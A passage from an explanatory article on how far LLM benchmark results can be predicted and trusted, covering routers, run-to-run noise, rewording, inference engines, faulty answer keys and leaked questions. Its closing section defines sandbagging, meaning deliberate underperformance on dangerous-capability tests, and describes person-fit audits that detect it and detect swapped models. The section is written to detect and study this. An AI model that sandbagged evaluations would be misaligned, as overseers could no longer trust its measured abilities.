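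Most combinations did about as well as chance or a constant prediction, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7. The predictably valid region was reasonably large at a tolerance of 20% errors, but the best model already scored 75%, so its predictor only had to reject a few questions the model would get wrong. The region shrank drastically at 10% and was close to zero for every predictor at tolerances stricter than 5%. The regions were even smaller when the same predictors were tested on BIG-Bench Hard, which they hadn't been trained on, and different combinations did best.

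One likely reason is that these text representations mostly capture what a question is about. An easy question about prime numbers and a very hard one use much the same words.

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, instead describes questions by what they demand. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. OpenAI's GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 5+. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could solve a question at each level as at the level below.

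Some of the scales measure difficulty that has little to do with ability. A question that contains ten simple additions and requires all ten answers to be right is harder to pass than a single addition, but it doesn't require better arithmetic, so it gets a higher rating for volume. A separate 19th number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

The ratings can explain why a model fails. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning, where an ability of 4 means a 50% chance of answering a level 4 question correctly. The model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems whose typical question has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales. It scored 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, an olympiad benchmark with demands around 4 and sometimes 5.

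For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. Each forest took the question's 19 numbers as input. They compared the forests with a Llama model that they had fine-tuned to predict success directly from the question's text.

| Test questions | AUROC from demands | Calibration error from demands | AUROC from fine-tuned Llama |
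|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.01 | about 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 | well below 0.75 |

This is the best evidence so far that a model's success on unfamiliar questions is predictable. The predictions were also well calibrated, with predicted and actual pass rates differing by about 4 points on benchmarks absent from the predictor's training data.

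But 0.84 isn't directly comparable with PredictaBoard's 0.7, because the 20 benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. GPT-4o scored 98.9% on date arithmetic and 27.2% on ChemLLMBench, a chemistry benchmark, so a predictor could get a high AUROC just by telling those two kinds of question apart. PredictaBoard's predictors had to separate passes from fails within MMLU-Pro. And an AUROC of 0.75 still means that when a question the model got right is paired with one it got wrong, the wrong one has the higher predicted chance of success in one pair out of four.

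### Routing by error rates in groups

A predictor can be useful without being right about every question. Routing, for example, sends each question to the model most likely to answer it well for its cost, and it can work using only each model's error rate on groups of similar questions.

Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, describe a method that does this:

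1. Turn a set of sample questions into embeddings and group the ones that lie close together.
2. Have every model answer the sample questions, and record its error rate in each group. This list of error rates is the model's profile.
3. When a new question arrives, find the group it is closest to.
4. Send it to the model with the lowest value of

$$\text{error rate in that group} + \lambda \times \text{cost}$$

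The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy a given saving is worth. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that the best possible router follows a rule of this form but uses the true chance of an error on the question instead of the group's error rate.

Suppose Oak, a large model, costs 10 cents per question and Pine, a small one, costs 1 cent. The table gives their error rates on three equally common groups of questions. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 for each cent spent, one cent counts as much as one percentage point of error, so Oak's cost adds 10 points and Pine's adds 1.

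| Group | Oak's error | Pine's error | Oak's error + cost | Pine's error + cost | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 10% | 12% | 20 | 13 | Pine |
| Medicine | 15% | 40% | 25 | 41 | Oak |
| Poetry | 30% | 20% | 40 | 21 | Pine |

The router's average error is (12 + 15 + 20)/3 ≈ 15.7%, at an average cost of 4 cents. Always using Oak would give an error of 18.3% and cost 10 cents. Sending a random third of the questions to Oak and the rest to the other model would also cost 4 cents but give an error of 22.1%. If cost didn't matter, the router would switch algebra to Oak and lower the error to 15%.

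A new model gets its own column of error rates by answering the sample questions, and the router doesn't need retraining. On public collections, including the EmbedLLM records, Jitkrittum and colleagues used this approach to route among more than 30 models that their router hadn't seen in training. *RouteProfile* (Xu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) builds a new model's profile without sample questions, using public information such as the model's family and published scores.

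Smaller groups could improve the router, but they also make the error rates noisier. If Oak and Pine had each answered 50 algebra questions, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 6 points, three times the gap. If we split algebra into ten topics with five questions each, we would learn almost nothing about which model is better at any one topic.

### Choosing among 3,811 models

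Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLEVAL*, tried routing with a far bigger pool of 3,811 models. Their system, SkillEval, uses a skill table like the ones described earlier. GPT-4o-mini listed the skills needed for each of 9,523 questions, and a clustering method merged these into 100 skills. A neural network then learned each model's level in every skill and how to estimate a question's difficulty from its text. They held out 1,905 questions from the same five benchmarks for testing.

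| How to choose the model | Share of 1,905 questions correct |
|---|---|
| At random | 40.47% |
| Always the strongest single model | 61.57% |
| Results on the ten most similar questions | 62.05% |
| SkillEval | 65.67% |

The strongest model, judged by accuracy on the training questions, is calme-3.2-instruct-78b, which has 78 billion parameters. It failed on 723 of the test questions (38%) that at least one model with at most 13 billion parameters answered correctly. Arda and colleagues present this as the opportunity for routing, and it does seem to suggest that small models have a lot of untapped ability.

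But the strongest model failed only 732 questions in total, so small models answered all but nine of those correctly. The 38% is therefore the strongest model's failure rate with those nine questions left out.

For each of the 155 GPQA questions that the strongest model failed, at least one small model got the right answer. This is almost no evidence of skill, because lucky guessing could produce much the same result. Each question has four options, so the chance that 20 independent guessers all get it wrong is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Across the 155 questions, 20 guessers would be expected to leave an average of only about 0.5 questions without a correct answer. The pool surely has far more than 20 small models, although many are close relatives that would repeat each other's guesses. A model picked at random scored 28% on these questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

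The nine exceptions all come from MATH, which has no answer options to guess from. Small models still solved 156 of the 165 MATH problems that the strongest model failed. This is more interesting than success on multiple-choice questions, but a huge pool of models still makes rare successes look common. If 300 independent models each had a 1% chance of solving a problem, at least one would solve it 95% of the time.

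A fairer measure is how many of these questions a router can get right without knowing the answers in advance. SkillEval got 1,251 questions right and the strongest model got 1,173, a net gain of 78, or about 11% of the 723. Retraining with three different random starts gave an average of 65.46%, so the gain doesn't depend on one lucky run.

Most of the 78 extra questions don't seem to need a question-by-question choice either. More than half are from MATH, where the "strongest" model scored only 37.5%. One of the baselines ranks models by a single IRT ability, so it always picks the same model, which scored 53.0% on MATH and was also slightly better on GPQA. Using that model for those two benchmarks and calme for the other three would get 1,222 questions right, or 64.1%. This rule has the benefit of hindsight, but it suggests that knowing which benchmark a question comes from is enough for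 about 49 of the 78.

SkillEval looks better as a way to save money. When it picked the cheapest model with a predicted chance of success above 80%, it nearly matched the strongest model's accuracy with a quarter of the computation.

### How much does the model's own record add?

SkillEval's predictions for single questions had an AUROC of 0.72 on the held-out questions. IRTNet, a rival method without named skills, reached 0.75. Both scored well below plain IRT, which reached 0.86 on questions that other models had already answered. Other models' results are apparently a much better guide to a question's difficulty than its wording, but they aren't available for a new question from a user.

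Arda and colleagues also tested SkillEval on 200 models that weren't in its training data. Before a new model has answered any questions, SkillEval gives it the average profile of 3,048 known models. The team then measured how the predictions improved as the new model answered more questions.

| Randomly chosen answers from the new model | Error in predicted benchmark scores (points) | AUROC for single questions |
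|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 0.682 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 0.686 |
| 500 | 4.9 | 0.690 |
| All 7,618 | 4.2 | 0.693 |

The right-hand column is the most direct evidence available on whether a profile can tell which questions a model will get right, and it isn't encouraging. Thousands of answers cut the error in the predicted scores by more than half, but they hardly changed how well SkillEval could tell the model's passes from its fails. Nearly all of SkillEval's ability to do this came from knowing which questions are hard for models in general. The model's own profile mostly helped predict *how many* questions it would pass.

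SkillEval is only one system, and it ties each question to a few named skills, which limits how closely it can fit individual results. A better system might predict more from a model's record. Even so, SkillEval's result is a reason to be cautious about a good AUROC, since a predictor can get one without using any information specific to the model.

### When the questions are unfamiliar

The SkillEval results described so far are for new questions from benchmarks it had trained on. Arda and colleagues also trained a version without any questions from two of the five benchmarks, MuSR and IFEval, and tested it on those two. On MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories, it scored 47.0%, about the same as the strongest model's 46.7%. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact instructions, it scored 41.0%, compared with 43.7% for picking a model at random and 73.1% for the strongest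 model.

Part of the problem is that 14 of the skills in IFEval had no training questions left. But fewer than a quarter of its questions involve any of those skills, so this can't be the whole explanation.

*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) examines why routers fail in this way. The study used two collections of recorded results, RouterBench with 11 models and SPROUT with 13, each assembled from several benchmarks. Its basic router finds the 100 training questions closest in meaning to a new one and picks the model that did best on those, allowing for cost.

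On familiar benchmarks, more than 95% of those neighbours came from the new question's own benchmark. This means complex routers mostly identify which benchmark a question came from, which explains why they barely beat a simple table of the best model on each benchmark. When Torti and colleagues removed the question's own benchmark from the training data, about 80% of the neighbours came from a single other benchmark. That benchmark was usually similar in topic or format, but its results were rarely the best predictor of which models would do well.

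They tried two partial fixes. The first, Family Adaptation, estimates how much a question resembles each known benchmark and uses those estimates to weight an average of the models' results across the benchmarks, so that one misleading benchmark can't dominate. The second replaces the text embedding with the internal numbers that a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, computes as it reads the question. The table shows average answer quality minus a penalty for cost, on benchmarks not used in training.

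| Router | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best single model | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| Nearest questions, text embedding | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| Family Adaptation, text embedding | 0.701 | 0.760 |
| Nearest questions, internal numbers | 0.701 | 0.773 |
| Family Adaptation, internal numbers | 0.716 | 0.777 |

On unfamiliar benchmarks, the ordinary router did no better than always using one model. Both fixes helped, though much less on SPROUT. SPROUT is also the better test of the second fix, because Torti and colleagues chose which layer of Qwen to use after exploring the RouterBench data. The internal numbers more often gave a question neighbours with the same answer format, such as multiple choice, but this didn't fully explain the improvement.

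### Questions that every model fails

However good a router is, it can't help with a question that every available model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens to recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If $\beta$ is the share of questions that all the models fail, no method that picks one of their answers can score above $1 - \beta$. The most that routing can add to the best single model is

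$$\text{largest possible gain} = P(\text{best model wrong}) - \beta$$

| Questions | Models | Best single model | At least one model right | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 of 330 |
| Programming contests | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 of 63 |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0 of 130 |

On MATH-500, the best model fails 16.4% of the problems and all 67 models fail the same 5.2%, which leaves a possible gain of 11.2 points. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 might also have wrong reference answers.

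The perfect result on GPQA looks like the lucky guessing in SkillEval's pool. Chen removed the options from 79 GPQA questions and had the models write their own answers, which a panel of five language models marked. Every model failed on 10 of the 79, whereas with the options, at least one model had answered each question correctly. The options could have helped through lucky guesses or by giving hints, but either way, a correct answer from at least one model means much less on a multiple-choice test than on one with written answers.

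People often use the average correlation between pairs of models' errors to judge whether combining the models will help. Chen shows that this average can't determine $\beta$. Suppose three models each fail half the questions. If either none or exactly two of them fail each question, with all four patterns equally common, they never all fail together. If instead either one or all three fail each question, again with all four patterns equally common, they all fail together on 25% of questions. Every pair of models has an error correlation of zero in both cases. On MATH-500, a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that the 67 models would all fail on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the real figure.

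The ceiling is the most that routing could achieve, and real routers fell far short of it. Chen trained several routers to choose among 15 models on a mix of mostly easy benchmarks. The simplest scored 90.6%, against 90.1% for the best single model, a difference well within the noise. Two more powerful routers did worse than the best single model. In another attempt, GPT-5-mini read each question along with a description of every model's strengths, and chose the best overall model every time.

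Chen concludes that a question's text contains little information about which top model will be right when they disagree. That may be too strong as a general claim. He didn't train any routers on the harder benchmarks or the 67-model pool, where there was more to gain, and SkillEval did gain 4 points. But the "strongest" model in SkillEval's pool was clearly weak at maths, and a router has less room to improve on a best model that is good at everything.

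### How narrow can "reliable here" be?

The number of questions in a group limits what we can claim about a model's pass rate on that group. Even if the model passes every question, we need 59 questions to be 95% confident that its true pass rate is above 95%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. To be equally confident that the rate is above 99%, we need 299.

More than a third of SkillEval's 100 skills have fewer than ten questions. Even a score of ten out of ten is compatible with a true pass rate of 74%, so a profile with 100 named skills can look much more precise than it is.

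Arda and colleagues also tested whether their skill levels add information that coarser scores lack. They measured the correlation between a model's level in a skill and its accuracy on held-out questions that need the skill, controlling for the coarser scores. When they controlled for the five benchmark scores, the average correlation was 0.135, which is low but higher than the roughly zero they got by shuffling the skill labels. When they controlled for scores on the 38 subtasks within those benchmarks instead, it fell to 0.021, so the 100 skill levels added almost nothing to the subtask scores.

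Those subtasks average about 250 questions each, which seems to be roughly the smallest group for which these records support a claim about reliability. For a group of that size, the records can solidly support the claim that a model passes 97% of questions like these, but they don't show which questions make up the other 3%. Predictors built to identify those questions mostly pick out ones that are hard for every model.

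The claim also applies only to questions from the same kind of source. For a new kind of question, the demand ratings give a reasonable first estimate, but a user with a specific job in mind would probably learn more by having the model answer 59 typical questions and marking the answers.

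## How far can the individual passes and fails be trusted?

A model can pass a question on one attempt and fail it on the next, or give the right answer in a format that the marking software rejects. The methods described so far nevertheless treat every pass or fail as a fixed fact about the model.

Many grading errors can cancel out in an aggregate score. If the software wrongly passes 50 answers and wrongly fails 50 others, the score is exactly right, but the record is wrong about 100 questions. These errors therefore matter more to anyone who uses the record to see which questions a model fails, or how two models differ, than to someone who only wants the score.

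### Running the same test twice

Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. A model therefore has some probability $p$ of passing a question. Two runs give different results if the model passes and then fails, which has probability $p(1-p)$, or fails and then passes, which is equally likely. The total is

$$P(\text{different results}) = 2p(1-p)$$

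This is 50% when $p$ is 0.5, 18% when it is 0.9 and 2% when it is 0.99.

Suppose a model always passes 600 of 1,000 questions, always fails 200, and has a 50% chance of passing each of the other 200. Two runs will disagree on about 100 questions, or 10% of the total. But the overall score, which averages 70%, typically varies by only 0.7 points.

Models A and B, from the earlier comparison, differed on 130 of 1,000 questions. Two runs of the model in this example would differ on 100, so much of the apparent difference between two similar models can be noise.

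Real models can be even less stable. *SWE-Proof* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 four times on 500 programming tasks, in several settings. The success rates were similar across runs. But in a setting that tested whether the model could write a faithful specification of what the code should do, it succeeded at least once on 72.2% of the tasks and all four times on only 23.6%. For nearly half the tasks, then, whether the model passed or failed depended on the run.

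Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choices, can make a run repeatable. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) tested LLaDA-1.5, a model that generates text by a different process called diffusion. Ten runs with the same seed gave identical results. Changing only the seed altered about 12% of the model's answers on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, with no clear change in average accuracy. A fixed seed therefore hides the noise, because another seed would have given a different and equally valid record.

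### What repeated runs buy

One fix is to run the test $R$ times and use the share of passes on each question to estimate $p$, the model's probability of passing it. The standard error of this estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/R}$. For a question with $p = 0.5$, the standard error is 0.25 after four runs and 0.10 after 25. Twenty-five runs of the full MMLU test would take about 350,000 answers per model.

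Another option, which takes less compute, is to run the test three times and keep the majority result. If $p$ is 0.9, the majority is a pass 97% of the time, and the chance that two majority results disagree is 5%, compared with 18% for two single runs. If $p$ is 0.5, the majority is as random as a single run. It makes more sense to mark such questions as unstable than to record them as a 1 or a 0, and four runs will give mixed results on about 87.5% of them.

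Repeated runs do much less for the aggregate score. With $n$ questions, the variance of the score is

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \mu_w / R}{n}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of $p$ across questions and $\mu_w$ is the average of $p(1-p)$. In the example, these are 0.16 and 0.05. Even infinitely many runs would reduce the variance only from 0.21/$n$ to 0.16/$n$, which narrows the confidence interval by 13%. The rest of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

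Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each. Repetition could narrow the interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the noisiest. He also derived the number of runs that gives the most precise score for a fixed budget:

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2} \cdot \frac{\text{cost of adding a question}}{\text{cost of one run}}}$$

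In the example, the best number of runs per question is about six if a new question costs 100 times as much as a run, and one if they cost the same. But this advice is for people who want a score. New questions don't make the results on the old ones more certain, so someone who wants a trustworthy record of individual passes and fails needs repeated runs.

### The same question in other words

A benchmark asks each question in one official wording, while users phrase the same request in many ways. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, tested how much the wording matters on six benchmarks:

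1. GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question, changing either its structure, such as the order of the clauses, or its tone, such as formal or casual.
2. The researchers threw out rewordings that shared more than 80% of their words with the original.
3. Two other OpenAI models and a small classifier checked that each remaining version still asked the same thing.
4. Questions with at least five valid wordings stayed in the study. This left between 106 and 902 questions per benchmark, typically with seven to ten wordings each.

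Between 18 and 21 models answered every wording of every question at a temperature of zero, meaning the software always picks the most likely next piece of text. The models ranged from the tiny Qwen-3 0.6B to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-Mini, so the study doesn't cover the best models of late 2026.

Faghih and colleagues define a question's accessibility as the share of its wordings that a model passes, and the model's accessibility profile as the full set of these shares. The table shows the share of questions that the median model passed.

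| Benchmark | Every wording | Official wording | At least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 18.5% | 49.3% | 76.6% |
| MMLU | 46.1% | 70.6% | 87.2% |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 58.2% | 74.2% | 84.1% |
| MATH-500 | 68.9% | 84.0% | 93.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 77.8% | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.5% | 2.9% | 6.5% |

On 11.3% of MMLU questions and 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions, the median model's result with the official wording was the opposite of its result with most wordings. Of the GSM8K questions it failed, the median model could answer 64% in at least one other wording. A fail is therefore weak evidence that a model can't answer the question.

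Some of this variation is noise. Repeating the GSM8K test with four models changed 1.2–2.3% of the results, even at a temperature of zero. But changing a question's wording usually has a bigger effect. In a smaller experiment at a temperature of 0.7, pairs of Qwen-3 8B answers to TruthfulQA questions differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Changing the wording had the bigger effect in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

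Faulty rewordings could account for some of the remaining mixed results. People who checked a sample of GSM8K rewordings disagreed with the automatic check on 2.3% of them. If such errors are spread evenly, a question with six rewordings has about a 13% chance of including at least one that asks a different question. That is large enough to matter, because the median model gave mixed results on only about 20% of GSM8K questions. Comparisons between models are safer because every model was given the same wordings.

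### Equal scores, unequal consistency

Two models can have the same average score but differ in how consistently they answer each question. One might pass 60% of questions in every wording and fail the rest in every wording, while the other passes every question in 60% of its wordings. If each question is asked in five random wordings, the first model passes all five on 60% of the questions and the second on only 8%. The first model also passes at least one of the five on 60% of the questions, while the second does so on 99%.

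Real models show milder versions of this. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B scored within 0.1 points of each other on MMLU when averaged over all wordings. But Llama 3 was 10.0 points better at passing all five wordings of a question, while Llama 3.1 was 9.3 points better at passing at least one. Llama 3 would be the better choice where nobody checks the answers, and Llama 3.1 where someone can spot a failure and try again.

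Faghih and colleagues report that such reversals occur in 53% of the 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages. That figure overstates how common the problem is. When two models have equal averages, the one that does better on one wording will tend to do worse on another, and with only two wordings instead of five, it must. Many of the reversals are also tiny. Only eight of the 118 pairs had gaps above 2 points that were statistically significant in both directions.

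Asking half of the questions in two wordings each measures consistency with the same number of prompts as asking every question once. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, this estimated each model's average score, and how often it passes both wordings or at least one, to within 5 points. The method works for summarizing how consistent a model is, but it gives no results for the other half of the questions.

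### The software that runs the model

Running a downloaded model requires an inference engine, the software that loads the model and generates its text. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on five popular engines and compared the results with those from Hugging Face's own software. They kept each model's weights, the prompts and the hardware the same and set the temperature to zero.

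A small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, showed the biggest difference. It scored 78.5% on GSM8K with Hugging Face's software and 61.9% with the Ollama engine, and 27% of its answers changed. Most of the gap seems to come from two hidden defaults in Ollama. It added an extra marker to the start of the prompt, even in the mode that should leave prompts unchanged, and it penalized the model for repeating itself. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points. In a separate test, turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7 points.

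Users can correct these defaults once they know about them, but rounding is harder to avoid. Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two words are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) changed one component of a single engine and got different text on 39–55% of prompts, though different text often leads to the same final answer.

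Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimization that consistently raised or lowered scores. Most of the models kept their order when the engine changed, because their scores were far apart. But the scores don't reliably show which results will change.

Repeating runs on the same engine doesn't reveal this problem. In most cases, an engine gave exactly the same score in all 12 of Pape and colleagues' runs. Ollama gave 61.9% every time, so a researcher who used only Ollama would have no reason to doubt that score.

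The effect of an engine also differs between models, so it can't be measured once and corrected for everywhere. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Switching from Hugging Face's software to an engine called vLLM made almost no difference to Llama or Gemma, but it shifted Qwen's results by 2.5 points on average.

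Hosting companies may add further differences by compressing a model or modifying the engine to save money. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI services, launched an index of how much accuracy each host preserves, relative to its own copy of the official weights. A developer's own services may also differ from one another. According to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), scores measured through the programming interface don't reliably predict how the chatbot that most people use will perform.

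When a response matrix combines records from several places, the source models may have run on one inference engine and the target model on another. A prediction method can then treat the effect of the software as a trait of the model. Researchers often can't check for this because papers leave the engine out. Of the 2,257 papers Pape and colleagues found that ran models locally without sharing code, only 36% named the engine.

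### Compressed models

Compression, or quantization, stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (*Accuracy is Not All You Need*, 2024) found that a compressed model can keep almost the same score while many individual answers flip from right to wrong and wrong to right. Until then, people mostly took an unchanged score as proof that compression had done no harm.

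Later work has tried to explain these flips. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes a study of 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports that the share of flipped answers was close to the average amount of probability that the alteration moved from some answers to others. Proskurina and colleagues, whose work *One Model, Two Precisions* also reviews, found that 4-bit compression does most of its damage on questions where the original model was unsure.

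That suggests that some questions are sensitive to more than one kind of change. If a model is close to 50–50 on a question, a new seed, another engine or a compressed copy could each change the result. It would be a mistake to add up the flips from these sources as if they affected separate questions.

A raw flip rate can exaggerate the effect of compression, because some answers flip even when a model is just rerun. *Sirius-Tiamat* cites a study by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips beyond those caused by changing the engine, restarting it or processing questions in different batches. If a compressed model flips 5% of answers and a plain rerun flips 2%, compression accounts for only about 3 of the 5 percentage points.

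### When the answer key is wrong

Repeating the test can't fix a wrong answer key, because every run is graded against the same key. But the records of many models can reveal the error. Suppose the right answer to a four-option question is B, the key lists C, and models that miss B choose evenly among the other three options.

| Model | Chooses B | Pass rate with the right key | Pass rate with the wrong key |
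|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Middling | 60% | 60% | 13% |
| Strong | 95% | 95% | 2% |

The wrong key reverses the order of the models, which is why such questions can have negative discriminations.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. They measured how strongly passing each question correlated with passing the others, and sent the 50 most suspicious questions from each benchmark to reviewers. On the benchmark where the method worked best, the reviewers confirmed that 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. The reviewers included two medical professionals and a psychologist who specializes in mathematics tests, but for two benchmarks the check relied on public sources such as Wikipedia.

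A figure like 84% is more impressive if a random sample would contain few faulty questions. Truong and colleagues also examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K and judged about 30 of them invalid, so a random 50 would have included about 15 invalid questions. Nearly all of the 30 had a sound question and answer key but faulty grading software. On one question, the software accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Such grading harms a correctness record as much as a wrong key does, because it records a model's formatting habits as mathematical errors. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards.

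Land and Bikel (2026) developed a sharper test in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, using 114 models and 20,986 questions. For each question, they fitted one IRT curve on which an extremely strong model always matches the answer key, and another on which it never does. They flag the question if the second curve fits better. One flagged question is how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The keyed answer is 150, and the right answer, 240, isn't among the options.

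GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of Land and Bikel's 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong key, excluding those with no clear best answer. Counting such subjective questions as problems, it found problems in 81% of all 874 flagged questions, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. It saw arguments from models on both sides, but experts did not confirm its verdicts, and it may share the strong models' mistakes. Land and Bikel reviewed the higher-ranked questions by hand and found that it detected many errors accurately but sometimes judged the key correct on questions that were really subjective.

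A much simpler method, ranking questions by how often the ten best models disagreed with the answer key, gave 91.5% instead of 95%. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the strong models in the matrix, and the IRT curves add a little.

The curves also can't be fitted to questions on which every model gives the same answer, such as Q4 in the toy table. Land and Bikel therefore inspected by hand the 27 questions that every general-purpose model failed. They judged that 22 had a wrong key and the other five were subjective. Most of these came from tests of which response is better, where one response was often too short to be useful. On a very hard exam, more of the questions that every model fails would probably just be hard.

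Any of these methods can flag a sound question. Land and Bikel flagged 874 questions, including six from GPQA, which experts had checked carefully. They think the six were flagged because weak models guess while stronger ones choose the same tempting wrong option, a pattern that looks exactly like a wrong answer key. A question that tests an unrelated skill can also look faulty. Deleting flagged questions without checking them would therefore reward models for sharing the mistakes of the strongest ones.

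### Leaked questions

Many benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. A model may then pass a question because it memorized the answer rather than worked it out, and the software will record a 1 in either case. If most of the source models were trained on a question, it will look easy.

Wrong answer keys offer one way to detect memorization. A model could match a correct key through skill or memory, but skill should not lead it to match a wrong one. Land and Bikel flagged keys in tests of choosing the better response, then checked how often models agreed with them. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model built to rate other models' answers, agreed 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Random guessing would match at most half of these keys on average, since each question has two or four options.

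This is suspicious but doesn't prove a leak. The model might have learned the same bad habits that produced the wrong keys, such as a preference for a certain style, or its developers might have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. The method needs enough wrong keys to work, so it can't detect a leak on a benchmark whose keys are all correct.

Rewording the questions can also test for memorization, because a model that has memorized the exact text should do better on the official wording than on new ones. In Faghih and colleagues' comparisons of larger and smaller models, the official wording scored about 2 points above the average of all wordings on GSM8K and about half a point below it on MMLU. Faulty rewordings could explain a gap as small as the one on GSM8K. These results show little sign that the models depend on remembering the exact text, but a model that has learned an answer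 may still recognize the question in other words.

The training data would be the most direct evidence. Skywork trained its model on 40 million pairs of responses drawn from public collections, which could easily overlap with the benchmarks, but it hasn't released the pairs.

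## Can a record show that a model was changed or is holding back?

Even a perfectly marked record can mislead if it comes from the wrong model, or from a model that underperformed on purpose. Most people use large models through an endpoint, an online address that takes a prompt and returns an answer. They can't see which model the endpoint runs, so a provider can save money by running a cheaper one under the advertised name. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging, and it is especially worrying when the test is meant to check whether a model has dangerous abilities.

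A model's average score can hide the fact that it was changed or is holding back, just as it can hide the effects of compression. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores 75% before and after compression, even though its answers to 15% of the questions change from right to wrong and another 15% change from wrong to right.

Some resellers do seem to swap one model for another. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and 187 research papers that had used them. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on the medical exam questions of MedQA through Google's own service, but the model sold under that name scored about 37% through each of the three resellers they tested. Of 24 resold endpoints, 11 failed a check of the model's identity based on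 its responses. They treat a gap in scores only as evidence that something differs, since an unreliable service could also cause one, and they call a provider's claim deceptive only if the responses match a specific other model.

### Records that don't fit the ability

An auditor who has only a single record from a suspicious model and other models' results on the same questions can use person-fit statistics, which measure how likely that record is for a model of its estimated ability.

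Take the three questions used earlier to work out an ability by hand, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and equal discriminations. Any record with two passes gives an ability of 0.8, but some of these records are much less likely than others:

| Record (easy, medium, hard) | Likelihood | Share of all records with two passes | Person-fit ($l_z$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass, pass, fail | 0.326 | 67% | 0.8 |
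| pass, fail, pass | 0.120 | 24% | −0.6 |
| fail, pass, pass | 0.044 | 9% | −1.9 |

A model is about 7.4 times less likely to fail only the easiest question than to fail only the hardest. Changing the easy pass to a fail multiplies the likelihood by $e^{-(\theta+1)}$, and changing the hard fail to a pass multiplies it by $e^{\theta-1}$. The ability $\theta$ cancels out of the product, which is $e^{-2}$, or about 1/7.4, for strong and weak models alike.

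The last column is the usual person-fit statistic:

$$l_z = \frac{\ln L - \text{E}(\ln L)}{\text{SD}(\ln L)}$$

$L$ is the likelihood of the record, and E and SD are the mean and standard deviation of $\ln L$ over all the records that a model of this ability could produce. A strongly negative value means the record is surprising for a model of this ability. Three questions are far too few to show that a model is holding back, since 9% of honest models that pass two of the three would fail the easiest one. But if a model keeps failing easy questions and passing hard ones over a couple of hundred questions, luck is a poor explanation.

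### Three audits

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used their safety records to test person-fit and two other audits, each of which needs more information on file than the one before.

| Audit | What the auditor needs | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Person-fit | Each question's difficulty and discrimination | Holding back on some questions |
| Ability comparison | An earlier ability estimate for the same model | Holding back on every question, and most swaps |
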